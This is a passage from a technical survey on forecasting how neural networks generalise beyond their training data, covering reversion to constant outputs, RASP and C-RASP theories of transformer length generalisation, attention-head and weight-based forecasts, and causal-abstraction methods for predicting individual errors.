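Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a different pattern for inputs with many dimensions, such as images and text. As the inputs become less like the training data, the outputs often move towards a single value. This value is close to the optimal constant solution, the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

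f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the training loss and the yᵢ are the training labels. For squared error, f* is the average label. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, so a classifier trained on ten equally common classes should move towards 10% for each.

The researchers tested this on eight datasets, using image networks and a small language model. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs usually were to the constant. One test set contained only Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify anyway, so that result is weaker evidence than the others.

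Their explanation is that training adapts each layer's weights to patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the signal they produce shrinks from layer to layer. The remaining signal comes mainly from the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers replaced the signal in a late layer with zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. The signal shrank in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale activations.

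The two exceptions they describe fit this account. Handwritten digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger signals than ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted when the images were blurred, but not when they had speckled noise. It gave higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases, the unfamiliar input contained more of something the network responded to. Something similar may explain the confident errors on blond men in CelebA, since each portrait is full of familiar features.

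Reverting to a constant is useful if the constant is a safe answer. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that reverts to these averages will abstain, because abstaining earns 0. The reward predictors did abstain more often as the images became less familiar, and they increasingly outscored standard classifiers, which have no such fallback.

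### Choosing between the two forecasts

For the network that learned x² on [−1, 1], reversion predicts an output near 1/3 at x = 3, the average of x² over the training range, while linear extrapolation predicts 5. Linear extrapolation is the better forecast here because the input is one-dimensional and has only become larger. In a ReLU network without biases, tripling the input exactly triples the output, so the signal grows instead of fading.

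Reversion is more plausible when an input has an ordinary size but an unfamiliar pattern, like a sketch given to a network trained on photographs. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited size, so it does not contradict the straight-line result. An image that is both unfamiliar and far brighter than the training images could lead to either reversion or straight-line extrapolation. Someone with access to the network's activations can check whether the signal in the later layers is smaller or larger than usual, but Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify exactly when reversion occurs.

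### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a sequence of tokens in layers. A mechanism called attention lets each position collect information from earlier ones. The same weights apply at every position, so a transformer trained on short sequences can run on longer ones. Length generalisation means that its answers on the longer sequences are still correct.

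Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed predicting which tasks a transformer will generalise on by trying to write each task as a program in RASP-L. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of a sequence.

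Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- **Realisability:** a single transformer can do the task at every length.
- **Simplicity:** a RASP-L program can express the solution.
- **Diversity:** no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs.

The last condition concerns the training data. Networks trained to count from one number to another using only sequences of the same length did not generalise at all.

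Copying illustrates how to predict extrapolation from the architecture. If all the tokens in a string are different, as in "a c d b", a short program can copy it by finding where the current token occurred before and outputting the token that followed it. After writing "c", for example, the model finds "c" in the original and writes "d". Researchers call the attention pattern that does this an induction head. The program works the same way for a string of any length.

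In the string "a b a a b", the token "a" is followed first by "b", then by "a", then by "b", so the program cannot determine which token should come next. Matching the last five tokens instead of one would help with short strings. But two tokens can form only 32 different runs of five, so every string of 37 tokens or more repeats at least one run. In a random string, different tokens will often follow the two copies. To copy reliably, the model must track its exact position in the original, and RASP-L does not allow the necessary arithmetic.

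The table shows some of the results. Parity means deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. For addition, the researchers labelled the digits so that the model could match them up, and tested sums in which a carry passes through every digit, such as 381 + 619.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, all tokens different | Yes | 100% at length 50 after training up to 40 |
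| Copying, only two tokens | None found | Failed |
| Parity, answer only | None found | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity, writing a running answer | Yes | 100% at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Addition, last digit first | Yes | 100% at 50 digits in most runs trained beyond 40 |
| Addition, first digit first | Only a long one | No generalisation |

The parity results are good evidence for the conjecture because the question is the same in both rows. When the model writes down the running answer, each new step depends only on the previous step and the next "1". But intermediate steps made the models less accurate when the task was to find the most common token in a string, as the conjecture predicted, because the steps required a more complicated program than the answer did.

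### Proving that no program exists

Failing to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with C-RASP, a fully defined language based on counting. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position and count the earlier positions that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results using "and" and "not". An extended version can use local information, such as the previous token, and periodic information, such as whether a position is odd or even.

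For example, the following program checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab":

1. At each position, count the a's immediately before it. The result is 0 or 1.
2. Mark the position if it holds a "b" and that count is 1.
3. Count the marks up to the end of the string, and answer "yes" if there is at least one.

In "bbab", only the last position gets a mark, so the answer is yes. No step depends on the length of the string.

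The researchers then proved that an idealised learner will generalise on any task with such a program. For each length n, this learner chooses the least complex transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. Because complexity stays bounded, the learner chooses among only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain.

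One way to prove that a task has no C-RASP program is to show that it requires passing more information from the first half of an input to the second than a program can. A C-RASP program can pass on only a fixed number of counts. In a string of 1,000 tokens, each count takes about 10 bits, so 20 counts carry about 200 bits. But copying a random string made from two different tokens requires one bit per token, or 1,000 bits. For a string of 20 tokens, the same counts would carry about 100 bits, and copying requires only 20. Success on short strings therefore does not show that a model has a method for long ones. Addition has no C-RASP program either, because adding zero to a number amounts to copying it.

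Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks with inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The successes and failures matched the theory, as did the results for a collection of regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The researchers found programs for 13 of these languages and proved that none exist for the others.

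Some of the correct forecasts were far from obvious. Transformers could learn to check whether a string of a's has an even length, but not whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones. The first task depends only on the position of the last token, and periodic information about position is enough to solve it. Transformers also failed to generalise on a language in which the last token other than "e" must be "b", although a machine that remembers a single token can recognise it. Standard measures of task complexity predicted the results much less accurately.

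The researchers chose each network's size and learning rate partly by its accuracy on inputs of 51 to 100 tokens, and for most tasks they kept only runs with perfect accuracy on short inputs. A success therefore shows only that some well-chosen configuration generalises. The failures are stronger evidence because they occurred despite this selection.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that generalisation begins at some training length but gave no way to calculate it. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute this length in general for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. They did find a computable bound for a more limited version of C-RASP, which is equivalent to transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do. The bound grows exponentially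 with program size, and they proved that it cannot be substantially improved. If a bound doubled with each unit of program size, a program of size 20 would need training strings of about a million tokens.

Two later papers aim for more useful bounds. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) measures strings in compressed form, so a thousand e's in a row count as e¹⁰⁰⁰. The required length then grows polynomially, which is much slower. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) jointly bounds the number and length of training examples. As its subtitle suggests, a few long strings can be worth more than many short ones. The paper leaves open whether its bounds can give realistic numbers.

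The yes-or-no forecasts have held up on longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 200 tokens from regular languages and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages with a C-RASP program and fell with length for the others. This pattern was the same across random seeds, whereas the results of the 100 copies of BERT on swapped subjects and objects varied. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, for tasks whose vocabulary grows with the input. Its guarantee relies on the same kind of idealised learner.

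### How far the theory reaches

Zhou et al. and Huang, Yang et al. experimented with transformers of at most 12 layers, training each from scratch on a single task. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a short program makes a task easy for larger networks to learn: a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together. Depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) can also affect which rule a transformer learns.

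The way a transformer represents position also affects length generalisation. Both groups mainly used either a separate learned vector for each position or no position information. When Zhou and colleagues switched to rotary embeddings, a method common in large language models, length generalisation got worse on every task they report, including counting and finding the most common token. So a short program does not guarantee length generalisation with a different encoding. Changing the architecture can also remove a predicted failure. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs, and reports better generalisation than its baselines on tasks such as copying, parity and addition.

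Pretraining text contains examples of many lengths, so it is often unclear which inputs are longer than those a language model saw in training. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses C-RASP to study whether pretraining changes what the architecture can do. It treats C-RASP as a model of the tasks on which transformers are likely to generalise, so C-RASP can be used to form hypotheses about large models but does not guarantee how they will behave.

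Models that reason before answering complicate prediction further, because the parity experiment suggests that a task with no program can become learnable once the model writes down intermediate results. A forecast for such a model should therefore depend on whether each written step has a short program. Even then, the model may fail if it skips steps or makes a mistake in a long chain.

### Choosing lengths and patterns to test

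Suppose a developer trains a small transformer to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. She could test it at 55, 100 and 150 tokens, since some failures begin just past the training range and others appear gradually. During training, she should place the strings at random offsets across the model's full context window, as both groups did. Otherwise the vectors for positions beyond 50 are never trained, and the model may fail there whatever rule it has learned.

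She also needs to distinguish a wrong rule from accumulated small errors. A model that copies each token with 99.9% accuracy gets a whole 100-token string right only about 90% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy does so about 37% of the time. Recording where the first mistake occurs helps to tell the two apart, because random errors should be spread along the string, whereas a wrong rule should fail where the next token is ambiguous.

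The proof for copying suggests where to create such ambiguity. Huang, Yang and colleagues show that after copying a "b" and a long run of e's, no C-RASP program can reliably decide whether another "b" comes next. The developer could therefore write pairs of strings that differ only in whether the run has 30 or 31 e's. After 30 copied e's, the correct next token is "b" for the string with 30 and "e" for the string with 31. She could then repeat the test with runs of 5, 10, 20 and 40, keeping the total length at 50 so that only the amount of repetition changes.

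Her matched control is a string of the same length with different tokens in place of the repeated e's. The model's training data included both kinds of string. If the model copies the control correctly but loses its place in the run of e's, repetition is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the theory has not explained the failure. Random test strings would rarely reveal the problem, because with two equally likely tokens, the chance that a given stretch of 30 is all e's is about one in a billion.

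The same reasoning applies to addition. Whether a column passes on a carry depends on the carry it receives only if its two digits add up to exactly nine, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Random sums therefore seldom contain long chains of dependent carries. Zhou and colleagues found that models that added the first digit first did well on longer random sums but failed when the chains were longer than those in training. Models trained on sums with carry chains of many different lengths generalised to the long chains as well.

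## Reading the learned rule from attention patterns and weights

One architecture can often learn several rules that fit the same training data, so predicting how a particular network will behave may require looking inside it. Li and colleagues examined the attention patterns of small transformers on ordinary inputs and used them to forecast which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar ones. Other researchers have looked for signs of the learned rule in a network's weights and in estimates of how much each input word contributed to its answer.

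### Two rules for brackets

The transformers had to label strings of brackets "true" or "false". Two rules fit all the training data:

- **Equal count:** a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Proper nesting:** a string is true if the counts are equal and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

For a string of length n, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols. Equal count requires o(n) = c(n). Proper nesting also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

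Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. For the OOD test, the researchers used 1,000 strings with equal counts of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, so the two rules gave different answers on all of them. Some models unexpectedly followed a third rule, also shown in the table, that a string is true if it begins with an opening bracket.

| String | Like the training data? | Equal count | Proper nesting | First symbol |
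|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | True | True | True |
| ((() | Yes | False | False | True |
|)( | No | True | False | True |
| )()( | No | True | False | False |

Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 models, which differed in their starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings.

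### Three groups of models

The researchers counted an answer on an OOD string as correct if it matched the nesting rule, so a model that always follows equal count scores 0% and one that always follows proper nesting scores 100%. One group of models scored near 0%, another had high accuracy, and a third group, of 18 models, scored about 55%. The third group used the first-symbol rule, which gives that score because about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket.

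The first-symbol rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so these 18 models cannot have relied on it in-distribution. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned this crude rule early in training and later learned to override it, but that the override works only on familiar data. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which would tend to remove unneeded weights. Many other one-layer models passed through a stage of about 55% accuracy before settling on the equal-count rule. A forecaster who had listed only the two intended rules would have been wrong about the 18 models and could not have detected the error from their in-distribution accuracy.

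The models in the nesting group also don't all follow the nesting rule exactly. Only three of the 270 models labelled every OOD string according to the rule, and 28 scored at least 90%. No one-layer model learned the rule, most two-layer models leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied greatly.

### Heads that track nesting

An attention head is a component that assigns its own set of weights to the positions in the input. These models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers measured the weight each head assigned from that marker to each bracket.

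A position in a string is a violation if more closing than opening brackets have appeared by that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to the violations from its attention to all the other positions. In "())(", only the third position is a violation, so a head that gives the four positions attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 tracks violations on that string. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

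Almost all of these heads are one of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions.

| String | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
|)) | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
|)((( | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
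|)( | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

The last string is out-of-distribution. Every such string ends with equal counts, so its last bracket is never a violation. Among the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

### How well the heads forecast the rule

Li and colleagues reasoned that a model whose heads track nesting on ordinary strings has probably learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the OOD strings. But only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head, so the presence of one predicts the OOD score better than its absence does.

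The researchers also tested the predictor on models they had not used to fit it. In one test, they fitted it to 150 randomly chosen models and applied it to the other 120. In another, they held out all 30 models that shared a particular depth and weight decay. The table gives AUROC scores for predicting which models belong to the nesting group.

| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out models | Held-out depth and weight decay |
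|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models were available for comparison, knowing how a model had been trained was more useful than looking inside it. The random test also makes the heads seem more predictive than they are, because it includes 90 one-layer models, none of which had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

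The 0.54 in the last row is unsurprising because models that share depth and weight decay differ only in their number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. But the 0.73 shows that we can use the heads to distinguish between models with nearly identical recipes. A developer who has trained several copies of a network needs this kind of forecast, since she can't use the recipe to predict how the copies differ.

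The second task was to turn English statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because these are the same word in the training data. They are different words in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

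Li and colleagues studied 79 models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. They looked for attention heads in the first three layers that paid substantial attention to the main auxiliary on ordinary sentences, and found at least one in 59 models. Of these 59, 76% preferred to move the main auxiliary on out-of-distribution sentences. Of all the models with that preference, 85% had such a head. The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76.

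Those percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models preferred the main auxiliary. Always predicting that rule would have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the attention heads. On ordinary sentences, a head that tracks the first auxiliary and one that tracks the main auxiliary attend to the same word, which may be why the gain was modest.

### Removing the heads

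A sign that predicts a behaviour may not help produce it. To test this on the bracket models, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This removes any pattern in the attention but leaves the rest of the model intact.

OOD accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads helped the model follow the nesting rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads were just as strongly associated with the nesting rule across the population, yet they made their models follow it less closely. Altering one head at a time gave the same pattern, as did replacing each head's attention with its average over the test strings.

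This reversal applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by attention on OOD strings. When they classified heads by attention on ordinary strings, as in the forecast, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings favoured violations on OOD strings, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment shows that a head associated with a rule can work against it, but not that most of the heads used in the forecast do so.

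Ablation lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its in-distribution and OOD effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The researchers suggest that models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. An ablation that does no harm in-distribution is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need the mechanism on other inputs. In the question-forming models, ablating the relevant heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there the sign did not measurably support or suppress the behaviour.

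### Does a forecast need a correct causal explanation?

Li and colleagues argue that attention patterns can help predict a model's behavior without explaining what causes it. Geneticists found that people with red hair respond differently to painkillers, and a doctor could use this association without knowing how it arises. They compare their position to instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe an unobserved reality. If nesting patterns on ordinary strings reliably accompany the nesting rule, a forecaster can use them even if the model computes its answer in some other way.

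Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, defend the causal side. They use a three-step ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

1. **Association:** certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses.
2. **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
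3. **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the model complied, a given change would have made it refuse.

Activations might predict refusal without causing it, because an earlier layer represents something else, such as an alarming word, that affects both. A forecast based on these activations could then fail on harmful prompts without alarming words. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers need causal assumptions to say when success with such a proxy should carry over to new conditions. Huang, Tao and colleagues found some empirical support for this, as causal variables predicted errors under distribution shift better than non-causal features did.

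The answer depends partly on what the developer wants to do. To choose among new copies of a model she has already studied, she needs only an indicator that was reliable in earlier copies. To fix a model, she needs to know what will happen when she changes it. If she relies on an association alone, she might strengthen a sign-matching head that she should remove. Lee and colleagues likewise require both a prediction that holds up on new data and an identified mechanism before they would approve an intervention.

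Forecasting is harder for models trained in a different way, because the association itself may change. A causal explanation could help, but an ablation on ordinary data does not provide one. Joshi and colleagues say that such an experiment supports claims only about the prompts and changes tested, and the correlation of 0.24 shows why that restriction matters.

### Straight paths between models

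A network's weights can also indicate its rule when one compares them with those of other networks. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the copies of BERT that had differed so widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. They took two copies with weights θ_A and θ_B and built a series of intermediate models,

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

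They then measured each intermediate model's loss (the error that training minimises) on ordinary MNLI examples. The loss stayed low all the way between two copies that both did well on the swapped sentences, and between two that both did badly. But it rose in the middle between a good copy and a bad one, so the two groups lie in separate low-loss regions, or basins.

To measure this, the researchers defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any stretch of the path. The barrier on a stretch is the most the loss rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends. Suppose the losses at five equally spaced points are 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The barrier over the whole path is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5. But between the second and fourth points, the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

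When Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by convexity gap, a model's group predicted its accuracy on HANS pairs with high word overlap. It was a much better predictor than sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises around a single model. The method also worked for models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the centre of a group moved further into it as training continued, so a developer might be able to forecast the final rule before training ends.

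Models in the larger group were sensitive to grammatical structure, but this also made them more prone to the constituent heuristic, which treats any complete clause in the premise as true, so the groups do not simply separate good models from bad ones. Group membership was a poor predictor of whether a model used the subsequence heuristic. In-distribution performance also differed between the groups, so ordinary test scores may already have shown part of what the weights revealed. The plain distance between two sets of weights behaved much like the convexity gap and is far easier to compute.

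This method may not transfer to image classifiers. Earlier studies found that separately trained image classifiers usually end up in the same basin once researchers match up their corresponding neurons. If all the classifiers share a basin, the basin cannot explain why they behave differently.

### Attributions on a few examples

Attribution methods estimate how much each input word contributed to a model's answer. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attributions on ten examples from a new dataset could show which of two models would be more accurate on the whole dataset.

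They designed scores to detect particular heuristics. In some of the HANS pairs that expose the constituent heuristic, the hypothesis is a clause that follows "if" or "unless" in the premise. For these pairs, the score is the attribution on "if" or "unless", since a model that follows the heuristic should give that word little weight. To get models with different OOD accuracies, they added varying amounts of data from the new dataset when fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

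The natural baseline is the models' accuracy on the same ten examples. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. PAWS here consists of question pairs with swapped words.

| Test set | Accuracy on ten examples | Best attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, subsequence | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% |

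The attributions helped only a little, and the best score in each row matched a heuristic the researchers already knew about. More general scores were right between 50% and 75% of the time. Attributions were most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. On an artificial task, they always ranked a model with 98% accuracy above one with 95%, whereas accuracy on ten examples did so only 58% of the time.

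Comparing different architectures was much less reliable. On PAWS, one score nearly always ranked two RoBERTa models below the ELECTRA and DeBERTa models. This was correct for the weaker RoBERTa model, which had 69.7% accuracy, but wrong for the stronger one, which had the highest accuracy of the four at 82.9%. The score apparently reflected the architecture rather than the heuristic. Singhal and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a few labelled examples is the more dependable guide when a developer doesn't know in detail how the new data differ.

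### Larger models and smaller populations

The bracket models had at most about 153,000 parameters and the question-forming models about 19 million. In both tasks, Li and colleagues knew two candidate rules in advance and had many models whose OOD behaviour they could measure, so they could check what each attention pattern meant. The developer of a large language model usually has only one final model and no short list of candidate rules. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to have less distinct roles in larger models.

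Two studies from September 2026 relax some of these conditions. Both examine circuits, meaning the units and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare the circuits that an image classifier uses for each class in different training domains, such as photographs and paintings. Their score is

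(average similarity between circuits for the same class) − (average similarity between circuits for different classes).

If a classifier's "dog" circuits have a similarity of 0.8 across domains, its "horse" circuits 0.6, and its "dog" and "horse" circuits 0.2 with each other, the score is the average of the first two minus the third, or 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Across 48 classifiers trained on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a domain left out of training, compared with 0.73 for ordinary validation accuracy. Computing the score requires no data from the left-out domain.

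The 48 classifiers differed in architecture, training method and regularisation. Those trained by the same method tended to have similar scores, so some of the correlation may come from recognising the training method. The bracket experiment shows that a forecast from the training settings alone can be a strong baseline, but the main comparison does not include one. The guarantee that the ranking will be right also assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which Banerjee and colleagues check by experiment but do not prove.

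De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied 13 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% on sums written in digits, but only 36.4% on sums in English words and 6.8% on sums in Italian words. For each format, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to a model's answers and defined the model's circuit as the top 1% of units. Models whose circuit for English sums overlapped more with their circuit for digits tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. For Italian the correlation was 0.47, which is not statistically significant with 13 models.

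Measuring the overlap requires running the model on the sums written in words, so it is not strictly a forecast. Both the overlap and the model's uncertainty can be measured without correct answers. In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared them, uncertainty explained slightly more of the variation in correctness than circuit use did for English sums, and about four times as much for Spanish ones. The researchers have no theory of when circuit use should predict correctness.

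When a model barely used its digit circuit on a sum written in words, it almost always got the sum wrong, but it could still get the sum wrong when it did use the circuit. A developer with one model and several untested formats could therefore start by labeling the format with the lowest circuit use, but high circuit use would not justify skipping a format.

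## Predicting individual errors from a model's intermediate variables

To answer some questions, a language model first has to compute intermediate results. For example, to decide whether an $8.50 item costs between $5 and $12, it could compare the price with each bound and then combine the two results. Huang and colleagues located such intermediate results by experimenting on ordinary inputs, then checked whether the model still computed them on unfamiliar ones. If the intermediate result is missing or garbled, the final answer is more likely to be wrong.

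These methods predict whether a model's answer to a new input is correct before anyone labels the input. They require running the model on that input, so they don't forecast the answer itself.

### Finding a variable inside the network

The price question comes from a task called PriceTag. A simple description of how to solve it has two true-or-false variables. L is true if the price is above the lower bound, and U is true if the price is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" if both are true. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple description like this fits a complicated system. The description fits a network if changing a variable in it has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

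Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, which moves activations from one run of the model to another:

1. Run the model on a base input, such as a $3 item with bounds of $6 and $10. L is false and U is true, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, such as a $2 item with bounds of $1 and $5, and save the activations at the place that might hold L. Here L is true.
3. Run the base input again with the saved activations inserted. In the description, L and U are now both true, so the answer should change to "yes".

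This pair of inputs can also rule out the possibility that the saved activations hold the price instead of the result of the comparison. If they did, the model would compare $2 with $6 and still answer "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's answer matches the description's.

A variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in the space of activations and exchanges only the part of the activations that lies along them:

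r_new = r_base + WᵀW(r_source − r_base),

where r is a list of activations and the rows of W are perpendicular directions of length one. Take a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), with base activations (2, 1) and source activations (7, 3.5). The new activations are (5, 5), which match the source along that direction and the base at right angles to it. DAS adjusts the directions step by step until the model's answers after the exchange match the description as often as possible.

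Huang and colleagues trained DAS on 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model had answered correctly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the language model they mainly studied, they located L around layers 8 to 10 and U around layers 11 and 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

### Counterfactual simulation

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes the located variable from a new input and inserts it into runs on k verified inputs, which are ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly. The score is the share of these runs that give the expected answer:

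score = (1/k) Σ 1[aᵢ = eᵢ],

where aᵢ is the model's answer in run i after the insertion, eᵢ is the answer that follows from the description, and 1[aᵢ = eᵢ] is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a tester replaces the dollar signs with lira signs, and the model answers "yes" to a new question. According to the description, L and U must both be true for the answer to be "yes". She inserts L from the new run into ten verified runs in which only L is false, so all ten answers should change from "no" to "yes". If nine do, the score for L is 0.9. If only four do, the model probably hasn't computed whether the price is above the lower bound, and its "yes" is suspect. She then does the same for U.

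When the model answers "no" to the new question, either comparison could be the cause. The tester can insert each variable in turn into runs where both are true and see which one changes the answer to "no". The model also seems to answer "no" as soon as L is false, without checking U.

The verified inputs have different prices and bounds, which can affect the answer in ways the description leaves out. Averaging over many verified inputs estimates how strongly the variable determines the answer regardless of the other details. The tester doesn't need the correct answer to the new question, because she can infer the expected values of L and U from the model's own answer.

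### Value probing and the cost of each method

Running the model on many verified inputs is slow. Value probing avoids this by training a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations along the located directions. The score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any value, max(p₁, …, pₘ).

In RAVEL, another of the five tasks, the task is to name the country a city is in, and the variable is that country. If the classifier gives Japan a probability of 0.92, the score is 0.92. If it gives Austria 0.40 and Germany 0.35, the score is 0.40, which suggests that the model does not clearly represent one country.

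An ordinary correctness probe learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it needs examples of both, while value probing learns only from right answers. The table compares the methods. N is the number of tokens in the answer, and k is the number of verified inputs.

| Method | What needs training | Needs wrong answers? | Model runs per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Nothing | No | N |
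| Correctness probe | Classifier | Yes | N/2 to N |
| Value probing | DAS and classifier | No | N/2 |
| Counterfactual simulation | DAS | No | N × k |

For a ten-token answer and 20 verified inputs, counterfactual simulation takes 200 runs and the confidence method takes 10. The "no" for the two causal methods is slightly too favorable, because the paper reports the layers with the best AUROC, and measuring AUROC requires some wrong answers.

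### Results on ten shifts

Huang and colleagues used three tasks besides PriceTag and RAVEL. In indirect object identification, a model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Ben were working at the shop, and Ben decided to give a pen to" and must supply the name that appears only once. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In UnlearnHP, the model is told to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and it fails if it reveals that a passage comes from one of them. The intermediate variable is the position of the unrepeated name in indirect object identification, the position of the chosen option in MMLU, and whether to refuse in UnlearnHP.

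Each task had two shifts that changed the form of the question but not the task itself. The researchers chose changes that lowered accuracy, although with longer Harry Potter passages accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The table gives AUROC scores for seven of the ten shifts. For the confidence score, it shows the best of four versions on each shift. The probe uses activations at the last token of the prompt.

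| Task and shift | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, lira signs | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| RAVEL, prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
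| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

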